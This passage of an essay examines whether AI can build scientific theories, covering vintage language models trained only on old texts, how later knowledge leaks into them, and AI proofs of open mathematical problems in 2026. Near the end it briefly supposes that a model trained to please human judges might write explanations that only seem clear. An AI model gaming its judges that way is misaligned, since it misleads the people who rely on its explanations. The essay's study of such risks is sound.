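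Letting the system request data is an improvement, because a theorist may need facts that nobody has collected, as Snow did when he traced the water supply. But the rule could be too generous. Suppose a system with texts up to 1911 asks for photographs of stars near the Sun during an eclipse. Astronomers could already take such photographs, so the assistants would report that light passing the Sun's edge bends by about 1.75 arcseconds. The system would then learn that Einstein's 1911 prediction was half the true value, while Einstein found the right equations without that measurement. The examiners could instead supply only results that someone had obtained by 1915, but then a system would gain nothing by devising a better experiment than anyone had done.

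The rule for passing also needs work. Lorentz and Einstein had the same equations for position and time, so a system could copy Lorentz's from its texts and have something formally equivalent to a large part of special relativity. The examiners would have to ask the system what the transformed time t′ means and whether it applies to every clock. Darwin stated natural selection without mathematics, so it is unclear what formal equivalence to it would mean.

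Benrimoh and colleagues warn that the examiners' instructions could guide the system by mentioning something that only hindsight shows to be important. Yet their own example for special relativity is to ask the system to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. This effect is a consequence of the 1905 theory, and nobody measured it directly until 1938, so asking about it gives away part of the answer.

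### Machina Mirabilis

Michael Hla, an independent AI researcher, has tried a simpler version with a model called Machina Mirabilis, or GPT-1900. It has 3.3 billion parameters (the weights that training adjusts). Hla trained it on about 22 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of text from before 1900. He then trained it further on physics texts and used a modern LLM to judge its answers.

Zhang reports that Hla wanted the model to arrive at quantum mechanics, special relativity and general relativity. One of his prompts described the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. The model once answered that light breaks up into a large number of separate pulses, which sounds like the idea Einstein proposed in 1905. But Einstein also said how much energy each packet of light carries:

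energy of the electron = hν − W,

where ν is the frequency of the light, h is Planck's constant and W is the energy the electron needs to escape. In potassium, W is about 2.3 electronvolts. A packet of violet light carries about 3.1, so it can free an electron and leave it with 0.8 to spare. A packet of red light carries only about 1.8, so red light frees no electrons however bright it is. The word "pulses" explains none of this. Newton had also described light as a stream of particles, so the general idea was available in old books.

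The model usually failed. According to Zhang, it mostly imitated the wording of historical texts and did not understand how the phenomena were related.

The occasional good answer is also hard to interpret because someone who knew modern physics had to recognise it. If a model gives a hundred answers and a physicist picks out the one that resembles Einstein's, the physicist has done the judging, which Poincaré considered the hard part. A fairer test would have the model choose its own best answer. Researchers could also count how often it proposes separate pulses when asked about something that waves explain well, such as the colours of a soap bubble.

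For general relativity, Hla gave the model Einstein's thought experiment about a lift. A good answer would have shown that the model could reason from the thought experiment, but not that it could have come up with the thought experiment itself.

The model's failures are not very informative either, because it is so weak. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, tested GPT-1900 without its later training on the harder part of a set of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren. It got 23.9% right, compared with about 25% for guessing. The questions are in modern English, which puts a model trained on old texts at some disadvantage, but a model this weak could hardly be expected to discover relativity.

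### talkie and other vintage models

Researchers now call a model like Hla's a *vintage language model*, a phrase from the AI researcher Owain Evans. The largest one with a published description is talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford released in April 2026 and described in *Introducing talkie*. It has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens of English text, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases. The texts end with 1930 because later ones were still under copyright in the United States. Luo and colleagues trained TypewriterLM on texts up to 1913 and compared it with several other models.

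| Model | Texts end with | Parameters | Tokens of text | Harder school science questions | Historical events recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 22 billion | 23.9% | 5.6% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 54 billion | 27.9% | 6.2% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion | 35.6% | 34.5% |

The last column shows how well a version of each model trained to answer questions knew events from before the model's cutoff. It gives the share of events that this version could both date correctly and say something true about. Qwen3-4B, a modern model less than a third of talkie's size, got 51.6% of the science questions right.

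Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" of talkie, with the same design and amount of computation, on text from the web. The twin did better on average, but about half of its lead on knowledge tests disappeared when the researchers removed questions that would have made no sense in 1930. The two models did similarly well on basic language and arithmetic.

Much of the remaining gap may come from transcription errors. These texts predate computers, so software has to read them from images of the pages, and conventional software makes many mistakes. In a controlled comparison, Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on such text learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on copies typed by people. Simple automatic corrections raised this to 68%. Modern AI software reads the pages more accurately, but it sometimes inserts modern facts.

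A vintage model can do some simple things that its training texts never covered. When Levine and colleagues showed theirs some examples of the programming language Python, which was invented about 60 years after the model's cutoff, it could write a few very short programs. Given a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, it wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. The model evidently had some grasp of reversing an operation, but this is very far from inventing a theory.

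Nobody has reported a vintage model that rediscovered a major theory. Levine and colleagues planned to release a larger one, comparable to OpenAI's GPT-3 of 2020, in the summer of 2026. In September, *Time Machine Experiments* still described talkie as one of the largest models of its kind. Even GPT-3 was far weaker than the systems that settled famous mathematical problems in 2026, so nobody has tried the test on a model nearly as capable as the best current AI.

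### How later knowledge gets in

*Leakage* occurs when later knowledge gets into a model or test meant to exclude it. An early version of the model talkie could identify Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and name laws he had signed. The final version can also give some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Its developers used a program to filter out texts with anachronistic phrases, but the program missed some. Later writing can get into the training data when a library catalogue misdates a modern book or when an old book has a modern introduction.

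Luo and colleagues traced their model TypewriterLM's knowledge of the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 to later volumes of journals founded before 1913. A catalogue may give only the year a journal began publication, so these volumes could pass the date filter. This is a particular danger for tests of scientific discovery, because scientists publish in journals that run for decades. *Annalen der Physik*, where Einstein published his main paper on general relativity in 1916, dates from the eighteenth century.

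To measure leakage, Luo and colleagues asked several models about events from before and after their cutoffs. Under the more lenient of two scoring rules, talkie recalled 53.3% of 719 earlier events and 0.9% (about nine) of 1,025 later ones. If it can recall only about half of the events it has read about, its training texts would contain about 17 of the later events. The true number could be higher, because a model is less likely to recall an event mentioned on one stray page than one covered on fifty. These numbers are small, but a single leaked textbook could invalidate a physics test.

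Another way to check a cutoff is to measure surprise, which is how improbable a description of an event is under the model. Surprise should be higher for events after the cutoff. For talkie it was, particularly for events from the 1950s and 1960s. But *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a model trained on classical Chinese texts up to 1840, shows that such a rise doesn't prove that a cutoff worked. That model's surprise began rising gradually before 1840, partly because historians did not compile the court chronicles for the years after 1820 until 1856. Surprise also rose in a model whose training texts included the history used for the test.

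Later knowledge can also enter after the main training. To make talkie conversational, Levine and colleagues first trained it on old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopaedias. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge its answers, which raised its average score for following instructions from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. After this process, an earlier version answered in bullet points, a style people didn't use in conversation in 1930.

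A judge that knows modern physics could pass on some of that physics, as well as a style, to the model it grades. Suppose it marks each of 10,000 answers as good or bad. Each mark carries at most one bit of information, so together they could carry 10,000 bits, or 1,250 characters of text. That is about 200 words, more than enough to state the equivalence principle. In practice a model would absorb much less. But if the judge gives better marks to answers that resemble the theory the model is supposed to find, the test no longer measures discovery.

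Luo and colleagues tried to avoid this by training their model only on answers whose words, apart from common ones such as "the", all came from a passage written before 1913. Another LLM chose their best version over GPT-1900 in 46.5% of comparisons, so the restriction did little harm to the results. They still used modern models to write some of the questions and select the examples. Mathematical reasoning may allow a cleaner solution, because a program can check a calculation or proof without relying on any theory of physics. Developers could then reward a vintage model for correct mathematics without needing a judge.

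### Which old texts a model reads

Vintage models train on far less text than modern ones, which may train on trillions of tokens, and very little of the vintage text is science. Books from Harvard's libraries make up nearly 98% of TypewriterLM's text, while scientific papers, from the journals of the Royal Society in London, make up 0.13%. Levine and colleagues think they could collect more than a trillion tokens from before 1931, but nobody can produce more text from that period, and an earlier cutoff leaves less to collect.

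The largest models are also trained mainly on English text. Einstein's papers were in German, and two Italian mathematicians, Gregorio Ricci and Tullio Levi-Civita, published the main account of the mathematics he would need in French around 1900. A model trained without these papers lacks knowledge that Einstein and Grossmann had, so its failure would not be evidence about whether knowledge is enough. Vintage models exist in other languages. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), for example, describes Polish models and 3.1 billion words of Polish from before 1918. A serious attempt to have a model rediscover general relativity would need a similar effort for German, French and Italian.

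Even a collection of accurately dated texts can contain hints about which ideas later succeeded, because people decided afterward what was worth keeping. Libraries and publishers have preserved the work of Maxwell and Lorentz more carefully than that of authors whose ideas about the ether failed. If researchers then choose a small set of physics texts for extra training, they will probably choose those that proved influential. Lorentz's local time, which a physicist in 1904 had to pick out from many other proposals, might then appear on every tenth page of the selection. Researchers can avoid this by including whole runs of journals, with their dull and mistaken papers.

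Sometimes a theory's main idea was in print before its credited discoverer proposed it. If a model were trained on texts up to 1857, for example, those texts might include Patrick Matthew's appendix on natural selection. Researchers would have to remove the appendix or accept that they were partly testing whether the model could recognise a neglected idea, though recognising one would still be a considerable achievement.

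### Disguised discoveries

In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues instead turn landmark discoveries into conceptual puzzles without the field's technical terms and ask a model to solve them. This lets researchers test the strongest current models without collecting old texts or training a model from scratch.

Suppose two towers signal to each other with birds, which always fly at the same speed past anyone who measures them, however fast that person is moving. A model has to predict whether people on a passing ship will agree with the towers about which of two birds left first. A model trained on thousands of explanations of relativity would probably recognise the puzzle as relativity with birds in place of light. An examiner could ask afterwards whether the puzzle resembled anything familiar, but the model might have used the resemblance without reporting it.

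A better check would be to change the puzzle so that the famous answer is wrong. For example, if the birds fly at a fixed speed relative to the air, everyone can agree on the order after allowing for the wind, and a model that still answers with relativity is repeating a memorized answer. Shi and colleagues did something similar when they added a rule that excluded the obvious solution. A disguise doesn't fix the method's other weakness, which is that whoever writes the puzzle has already found the problem, removed the irrelevant facts and pointed out the assumption that matters.

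Wolf suggested testing a model on a discovery made after its training cutoff, to see whether it starts to ask the right questions. This would combine a real cutoff with a powerful model. Some models with recent cutoffs already exist, because economists want to test financial forecasts using models trained only on data from before the forecast date. *Wieszcz-XIX* mentions a series with a separate version for each year from 1999 to 2024. Researchers could ask the 2011 version what the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR might be good for. But according to Luo and colleagues, the largest models of this kind have only 4 billion parameters. The strongest models have such recent cutoffs that few major theories have appeared since, and nobody can yet be sure which new ideas will turn out to be major.

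### Finding the question and answering it

Suppose a model trained only on texts from before 1907 proposed the equivalence principle and built a theory on it, without anyone telling it to think about gravity. Knowledge and a built-in goal would then have been enough for at least one machine to produce a major theory, and Zahavy's claim that LLMs are structurally incapable of such a step would be false.

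Failure would show much less than success, even with a much better model. Thousands of physicists had the same texts in 1907, and all but one of them failed to find the theory. A model that could find it in one attempt out of a thousand would need about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, since 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95. It would also have to identify a good theory among the 3,000 attempts.

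Examiners could learn more by giving the model help in stages and recording how much it needs. For general relativity and a model trained on texts up to the end of 1906, the stages might be as follows.

| What the examiners add | What the model still has to do |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Decide that gravity deserves years of work |
| The subject, gravity | Notice that Newton's instant pull conflicts with special relativity |
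| The conflict | Find a principle to guide a new theory |
| The equivalence principle | Connect gravity with curved spacetime |
| The idea of curved spacetime and its mathematics | Find the equations and check them against Mercury's orbit |

Even Einstein had help with the mathematics from Grossmann. Zahavy denies only that LLMs can come up with the assumptions, so he should expect them to succeed near the bottom of the table and fail when they have to supply the principle themselves. The Machina Mirabilis result doesn't bear on this, because Hla gave the model the lift thought experiment and it still mostly failed.

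The test at the top of the table should require the model to choose which problems to work on. Any model can list 200 unsolved problems, including gravity. The examiners could give it 1,000 hours of computing time to divide among them. Spending 5 hours on each would show no preference for any problem. But if the model spends 300 hours on gravity and can identify what is wrong with Newton's theory, it has shown some of the taste that Hassabis thinks will be hardest for machines.

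The examiners should also give some copies of the model false leads, in equally confident language. They could tell one copy to look for the planet Vulcan and another to adjust the power of distance in Newton's law, as Hall did. A model that builds a theory on any lead it is given would eventually build one on the equivalence principle too. Success with that principle would count for more if the copies given false leads worked on them for a while and then gave them up.

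## Whether AI's proofs and discoveries of 2026 amount to theory-building

A model that solves an open problem cannot have found the answer in its training texts. In 2026, AI systems solved a series of such problems, nearly all in mathematics and theoretical computer science.

| Date in 2026 | What AI systems established | Who posed the problem |
|---|---|---|
| 20 May | Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false | Paul Erdős, 1946 |
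| By August | The Jacobian conjecture is false | Ott-Heinrich Keller, 1939 |
| 8 September | The Navier–Stokes equations for fluids can break down when a force acts on the fluid | Clay Mathematics Institute, 2000 |
| October | The local smoothing conjecture is true | Christopher Sogge, 1991 |
| 20 November | The Riemann hypothesis is true | Bernhard Riemann, 1859 |
| 23 November | VP ≠ VNP | Leslie Valiant, late 1970s |
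| 4 December | The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture is false | Topologists, following a question Poincaré asked in 1904 |

The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial maps, such as the one that sends each point (x, y) to (x + y², y). This map scales every small area by the same factor, 1, and another polynomial map, (x − y², y), undoes it. Keller conjectured that any polynomial map with a constant, non-zero scaling factor can be undone by another polynomial map. A counterexample is easy to check because it must send two different points to the same place, but finding one among a huge number of candidates was hard. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* suggests that the AI combined a learned intuition with extensive computer search, which is close to Simon's picture of discovery.

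VP ≠ VNP concerns two ways of adding up products from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a 20-by-20 table, each has about 2.4 billion billion terms, but a shortcut gives the determinant in a few thousand steps. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that Anthropic and then OpenAI had released proofs that the permanent has no comparable shortcut using only additions and multiplications.

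The local smoothing conjecture limits how sharply waves can focus. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), the conjecture's proof also settles two other central conjectures of analysis. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) describes the December result, a construction of spaces that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly.

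In August 2026, the British mathematician Timothy Gowers noted in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that almost all of AI's most famous results were counterexamples. He expected his observations to become outdated quickly, and by the end of November the most famous results included three major proofs.

### How AI disproved the unit-distance conjecture

Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly 1 apart. A row of points gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős improved on this by shrinking a grid. In a large grid of whole-number points, each point has twelve others at distance 5, because 25 equals both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4². Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size turns those distances into 1 and gives about 6n pairs. Other distances give even more pairs, but they need larger grids, and the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n. Erdős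 conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better.

The model's construction begins by treating grid points as *Gaussian integers*, numbers of the form a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. The number 5 is prime among the ordinary whole numbers, but here it factorises as (2 + i)(2 − i). Squaring 2 + i gives 3 + 4i, which is one of the twelve steps of length 5. Each prime that splits like this supplies more steps of equal length. Erdős's method uses more and more primes within this number system. The model instead kept a fixed set of primes and moved to larger and larger number systems, where each of those primes splits into more and more factors.

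Each number in such a system corresponds to a point in a space of many dimensions, and the construction projects a region of that space onto the plane. It yields at least n^(1+δ) pairs for infinitely many values of n, where δ is a fixed positive number. OpenAI (2026) reports that the mathematician Will Sawin has since shown that δ can be 0.014. The gain is small, but for large enough n the construction yields more pairs than the grid does.

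OpenAI asked outside mathematicians to check the proof, and nine of them published a simplified version with comments, *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues). They found precedents for nearly every ingredient. Number theorists had worked out in the 1960s how to build the infinite towers of number systems that the construction needs, and others had used such towers to design codes and pack spheres. The new step was to let the number systems grow without limit in this problem.

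Experts had not found a counterexample partly because they believed Erdős's conjecture. In Alon and colleagues' paper, Thomas Bloom writes that a mathematician would have had to spend a lot of time on the problem, seriously try to disprove the conjecture, believe that other number systems might help, and know enough of the relevant number theory. Few people met all four conditions. Sawin adds that the natural first attempt, with one larger number system, gives exactly Erdős's old bound, so there was no sign that changing the system would help. Jacob Tsimerman had tried to build a counterexample from number systems of limited size. He had thought of letting them grow, but found the idea "very scary" because such calculations often fail after much work.

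This resembles the situation of Huxley and his contemporaries, since the pieces were in print and many people wanted the answer. Melanie Matchett Wood thinks the nine mathematicians could have found the counterexample if someone had brought them together a month earlier to look for one. But nobody had a reason to bring them together.

Sendhil Mullainathan, who worked on the orbit experiment, considers the result a real conceptual advance. According to Zhang, he said that the model had not relied on brute-force search and had introduced some small new abstractions, though it still combined ideas from the existing literature. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, was more modest, telling Scientific American for *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new". The two descriptions are compatible, because the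 proof brought to geometry a way of thinking that another field already had. Fixing the primes and varying the number system is a real change in how to look at the problem, but Arul Shankar, another of the nine, points out that it is a familiar move in some parts of number theory.

Gowers proposes measuring the difficulty of a proof by the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. A simple version of the score is 2k + t, where k is the length of the hints in bits and t is the time the expert then takes. For the unit-distance problem, he thinks the hints would be fairly short: look for a counterexample, generalise the best known construction, and try number systems of increasing size with primes that stay small. Gowers accepts that the score needs adjusting for hints that are short but very surprising. This adjustment would matter a lot for special relativity. The hint "Lorentz's local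 time is simply time" is very short and would have saved Poincaré years, but few physicists in 1904 would have thought it worth trying.

### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis that nobody can read

The Riemann hypothesis limits how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. A standard formula estimates that there are about 78,628 primes below a million, and the true number is 78,498, so the estimate is off by 130. If the hypothesis is true, the error for any number x above 2,657 is less than

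√x × ln x ÷ 8π,

which is about 550 when x is a million. Mathematicians could check this for particular numbers, but for more than 160 years nobody could prove it for all of them.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) summarises his account. He says he steered the work from a simpler mathematical setting towards one where two ideas might combine, and that Anthropic's model Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. So a person supplied more of the direction than in the unit-distance case.

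The proof is about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. That is probably more Lean code than people have ever written, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). Reading it nonstop at one line per second would take more than six months. Independent mathematicians confirmed within a day that the proof is valid, using several checking programs. The proof also covers a more general version of the hypothesis.

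A Lean proof is always long, because it spells out details that a mathematician would skip. But when Alpöge tried to produce a version for people, it passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). The proof may contain important new concepts, but mathematicians would have to extract them before anyone could use them elsewhere. Shalyt and colleagues had considered a similar possibility in physics, that an AI system might rely on mathematics it could not explain to people. They suggest people might recognise such a discovery by how much it compresses what it describes. By that standard, 17 million lines are unpromising, though they may contain a much shorter proof.

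### Who chose the questions and what changed afterwards

People posed all seven problems in the table. OpenAI's staff ran their model on a collection of Erdős's problems, and Alpöge had been drawn to the Riemann hypothesis since he was a student. Daniel Litt, another of the nine mathematicians, observes that AI's best independent work has come from going through whole lists of problems and solving some, whereas a person picks a few questions and tries to understand them deeply.

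The models did make some choices of their own. In the recorded reasoning behind the unit-distance result, the model mostly tried to disprove the conjecture, although nearly all experts thought it was true. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but had improved a known bound on the function Riemann studied. These are signs of judgement about what to try within a problem, and they show that a model can reach a worthwhile result it was not asked for. They are still far from choosing a neglected difficulty and working on it for eight years, as Einstein did.

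People also set the standard of success, a valid proof, which a computer could check without understanding anything about primes or geometry. No such test existed for natural selection in 1858. The September result on fluids also shows how much human groundwork can matter. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had announced progress on the problem hours before OpenAI's solution, following a programme begun by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Guillen (2026), in *Happy, those able to know the causes of things*, cites the credit Buckmaster gave those two in support of his view that good ideas from an LLM should make mathematicians proud of what they collectively built.

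So far none of the seven results seems to have reorganised a field. The local smoothing proof comes closest to explaining many things at once, but mathematicians had already found the unifying structure by showing that this conjecture would imply the other two. Bloom thinks the unit-distance result will lead number theorists to look at other problems in geometry. He also says it introduced no powerful new geometric tools, which a proof of the conjecture would probably have needed.

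It is early to judge, because a single solution can have large consequences. Shalyt and colleagues give the example of Karl Schwarzschild, who in 1916 found a particular solution of Einstein's equations. It added no principle to general relativity, but it led physicists to black holes and changed how they understood the theory. The new four-dimensional spheres could do something similar for topology if mathematicians find out what makes them possible.

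### Whether a solution brings understanding

*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), published on 11 September, presents a declaration signed by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. The signatories accept that AI can now solve major problems, but argue that solving a problem is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. In the past, a solution to a famous problem reliably contained new insights, which other mathematicians discussed and simplified until they could teach them to students. AI companies use the same problems as benchmarks and often announce solutions before anyone has isolated the ideas in them. The signatories fear that a flood of true-or-false answers could do more harm than good.

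In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) gives an example of learning from a problem without solving it. When he was about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and began by looking at the gaps between cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 have gaps of 7, 19, 37 and 61. The gaps between those are 12, 18 and 24, which in turn have gaps of 6 and 6. He found that repeating this process with nth powers always leads to a constant row whose value is n! (n factorial). He never proved the theorem, but he understood the subject much better when he later studied it.

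Gowers did not sign, because some mathematicians, including him, care mainly about solving problems and value understanding as a means to that end. This disagreement is about what mathematicians should want, and it doesn't affect the difference between settling a question and building a theory.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, objects in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that mathematicians already rely on proofs no individual can fully absorb. One example is the classification of finite simple groups, which runs to thousands of pages. So no single person has to understand all of a theory. But the classification ends in a list that mathematicians can understand and use, and specialists can explain the strategy behind it. The Riemann proof has no such summary yet.

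Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, though they expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. The blogger dynomight (2026), in *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, describes such a gap from experience. AI often does in minutes what would have taken dynomight hours, but it makes dynomight only about 50% more productive because it is still bad at some parts of the work. AI would produce the same gain if it did a third of the job instantly and left the rest unchanged.

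### Physics and biology

Physics provides the clearest evidence that models no longer lack knowledge. A Yale-led team examined 250 answers from leading models that had been marked wrong on six widely used physics tests. Only 12 contained physics errors, according to The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026). The others were marked wrong because the tests had ambiguous definitions, incorrect reference answers or graders that rejected correct answers. After the researchers fixed or removed the flawed questions, scores that had been as low as 30% rose to as much as 94%.

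The size of that rise is partly misleading. One model went from about 32% on a test called CritPt to 94.4% (51 of 54) on the problems that the researchers kept. The new score counts a problem as solved if any of four attempts is right, so a model with an independent 50% chance on each attempt would score about 94%. The two figures also cover different sets of problems, so they are not directly comparable. The finding of 12 real errors in 250 is more useful, though it applies only to written problems with answers that someone can check.

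John Sous, one of the Yale researchers, expects AI to do extremely well on any well-defined problem, however hard. He thinks interesting physics begins earlier, when someone meets a confusing phenomenon and builds a model to explain it, a process he calls "very artistic". His colleague Logan Wright has let Claude control laser pulses aimed at a rubidium atom and collect the results. In one night, this can produce what would take a person a week. But Wright's group had already chosen the atom, the laser and the quantity to measure.

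AI's best contributions to theoretical physics are formulas, including the dark matter formula and the one for particle collisions that corrected a long-held assumption. Particle physicists often derive an approximate theory, valid at low energies, from a deeper one. Shalyt and colleagues also mention programs that work in the opposite direction, from the approximation towards the deeper theory. This is closer to theory-building than most of AI's work in physics, but the programs search within a framework that physicists already use.

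AlphaFold, a DeepMind program that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, is still AI's outstanding achievement in biology. It surpassed decades of human effort, and biologists use its predictions constantly, but it does not state a principle that explains why a protein folds as it does. Shalyt and colleagues argue that a system like this cannot go through a crisis in Kuhn's sense, because it contains no explicit claim for an anomaly to contradict. If it makes mistakes, its developers can only retrain it. Systems such as Robin do state hypotheses in words, but so far these have concerned particular diseases and drugs.

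As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have credited an AI system with a new principle or framework in physics or biology. Even a good candidate might take years to establish because, as Hontas Farmer argues in *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026), only observations can settle a theory of nature. A machine could therefore have proposed an important theory this year without anyone being able to tell.

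### Whether theories will follow from enough solved problems

People have often arrived at theories while working on problems that others had set. Around 1830 Évariste Galois wanted to know which polynomial equations a general formula can solve, a question mathematicians had studied for centuries. To answer it, he used the idea of a group, which physicists and chemists now use to describe symmetry. Planck was trying to explain a spectrum that Kirchhoff had made into a well-known problem. More recently, Larry Guth and Nets Katz almost completely solved another of Erdős's problems about distances, and mathematicians have since used the tools they brought in to solve many others. If theories can be by-products of solving set problems, AI may start to produce theories simply by solving harder problems.

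In a footnote to his comments on the unit-distance result, Gowers guesses that AI will soon reach a high level at building theories, formulating definitions and asking interesting questions. M. Levent Doğan, who wrote the second reply to the Fields medallists, asks why anyone should assume that AI will become extremely good at proving theorems but remain weak at the rest of mathematics.

One possible reason is that people build theories partly because they cannot manage without them. A mathematician who faces a 250,000-page argument has to find a concept that shortens it or give up, but a machine can keep going. Tsimerman thinks one of AI's advantages is that it can explore difficult territory longer than people can without being overwhelmed, and the same advantage reduces its need for new concepts.

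Whether a concept is worth inventing also depends on how many problems it helps with. Suppose that it takes 1,000 lines to define a new concept and prove its basic properties, and that the concept then saves 200 lines in every proof that uses it. Introducing it adds 800 lines overall if it is used in one proof, but saves 1,000 if it is used in ten. Scoring a system on one problem at a time therefore doesn't reward it for introducing the concept, even if the concept would transform the field. If developers instead scored the total length of many proofs, including the lines needed to set up new concepts, the same system might begin to look for ideas like Galois's. Grant Sanderson, who makes popular videos about mathematics, proposes a similar change for people in *If math is more than proof* (2026). He wants universities to give new and compelling explanations the kind of credit that proofs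 of open problems have had. But an explanation is harder to score than a proof, and a model trained to please human judges might learn to write explanations that only seem clear.

Litt's own field, arithmetic geometry, may be a good place to watch for a change. He thinks well-known problems there usually need new theory rather than a clever argument, and many of his colleagues work on long programmes instead of single problems. In May he reported that AI had had very little effect on such fields so far, but he did not expect this to last.
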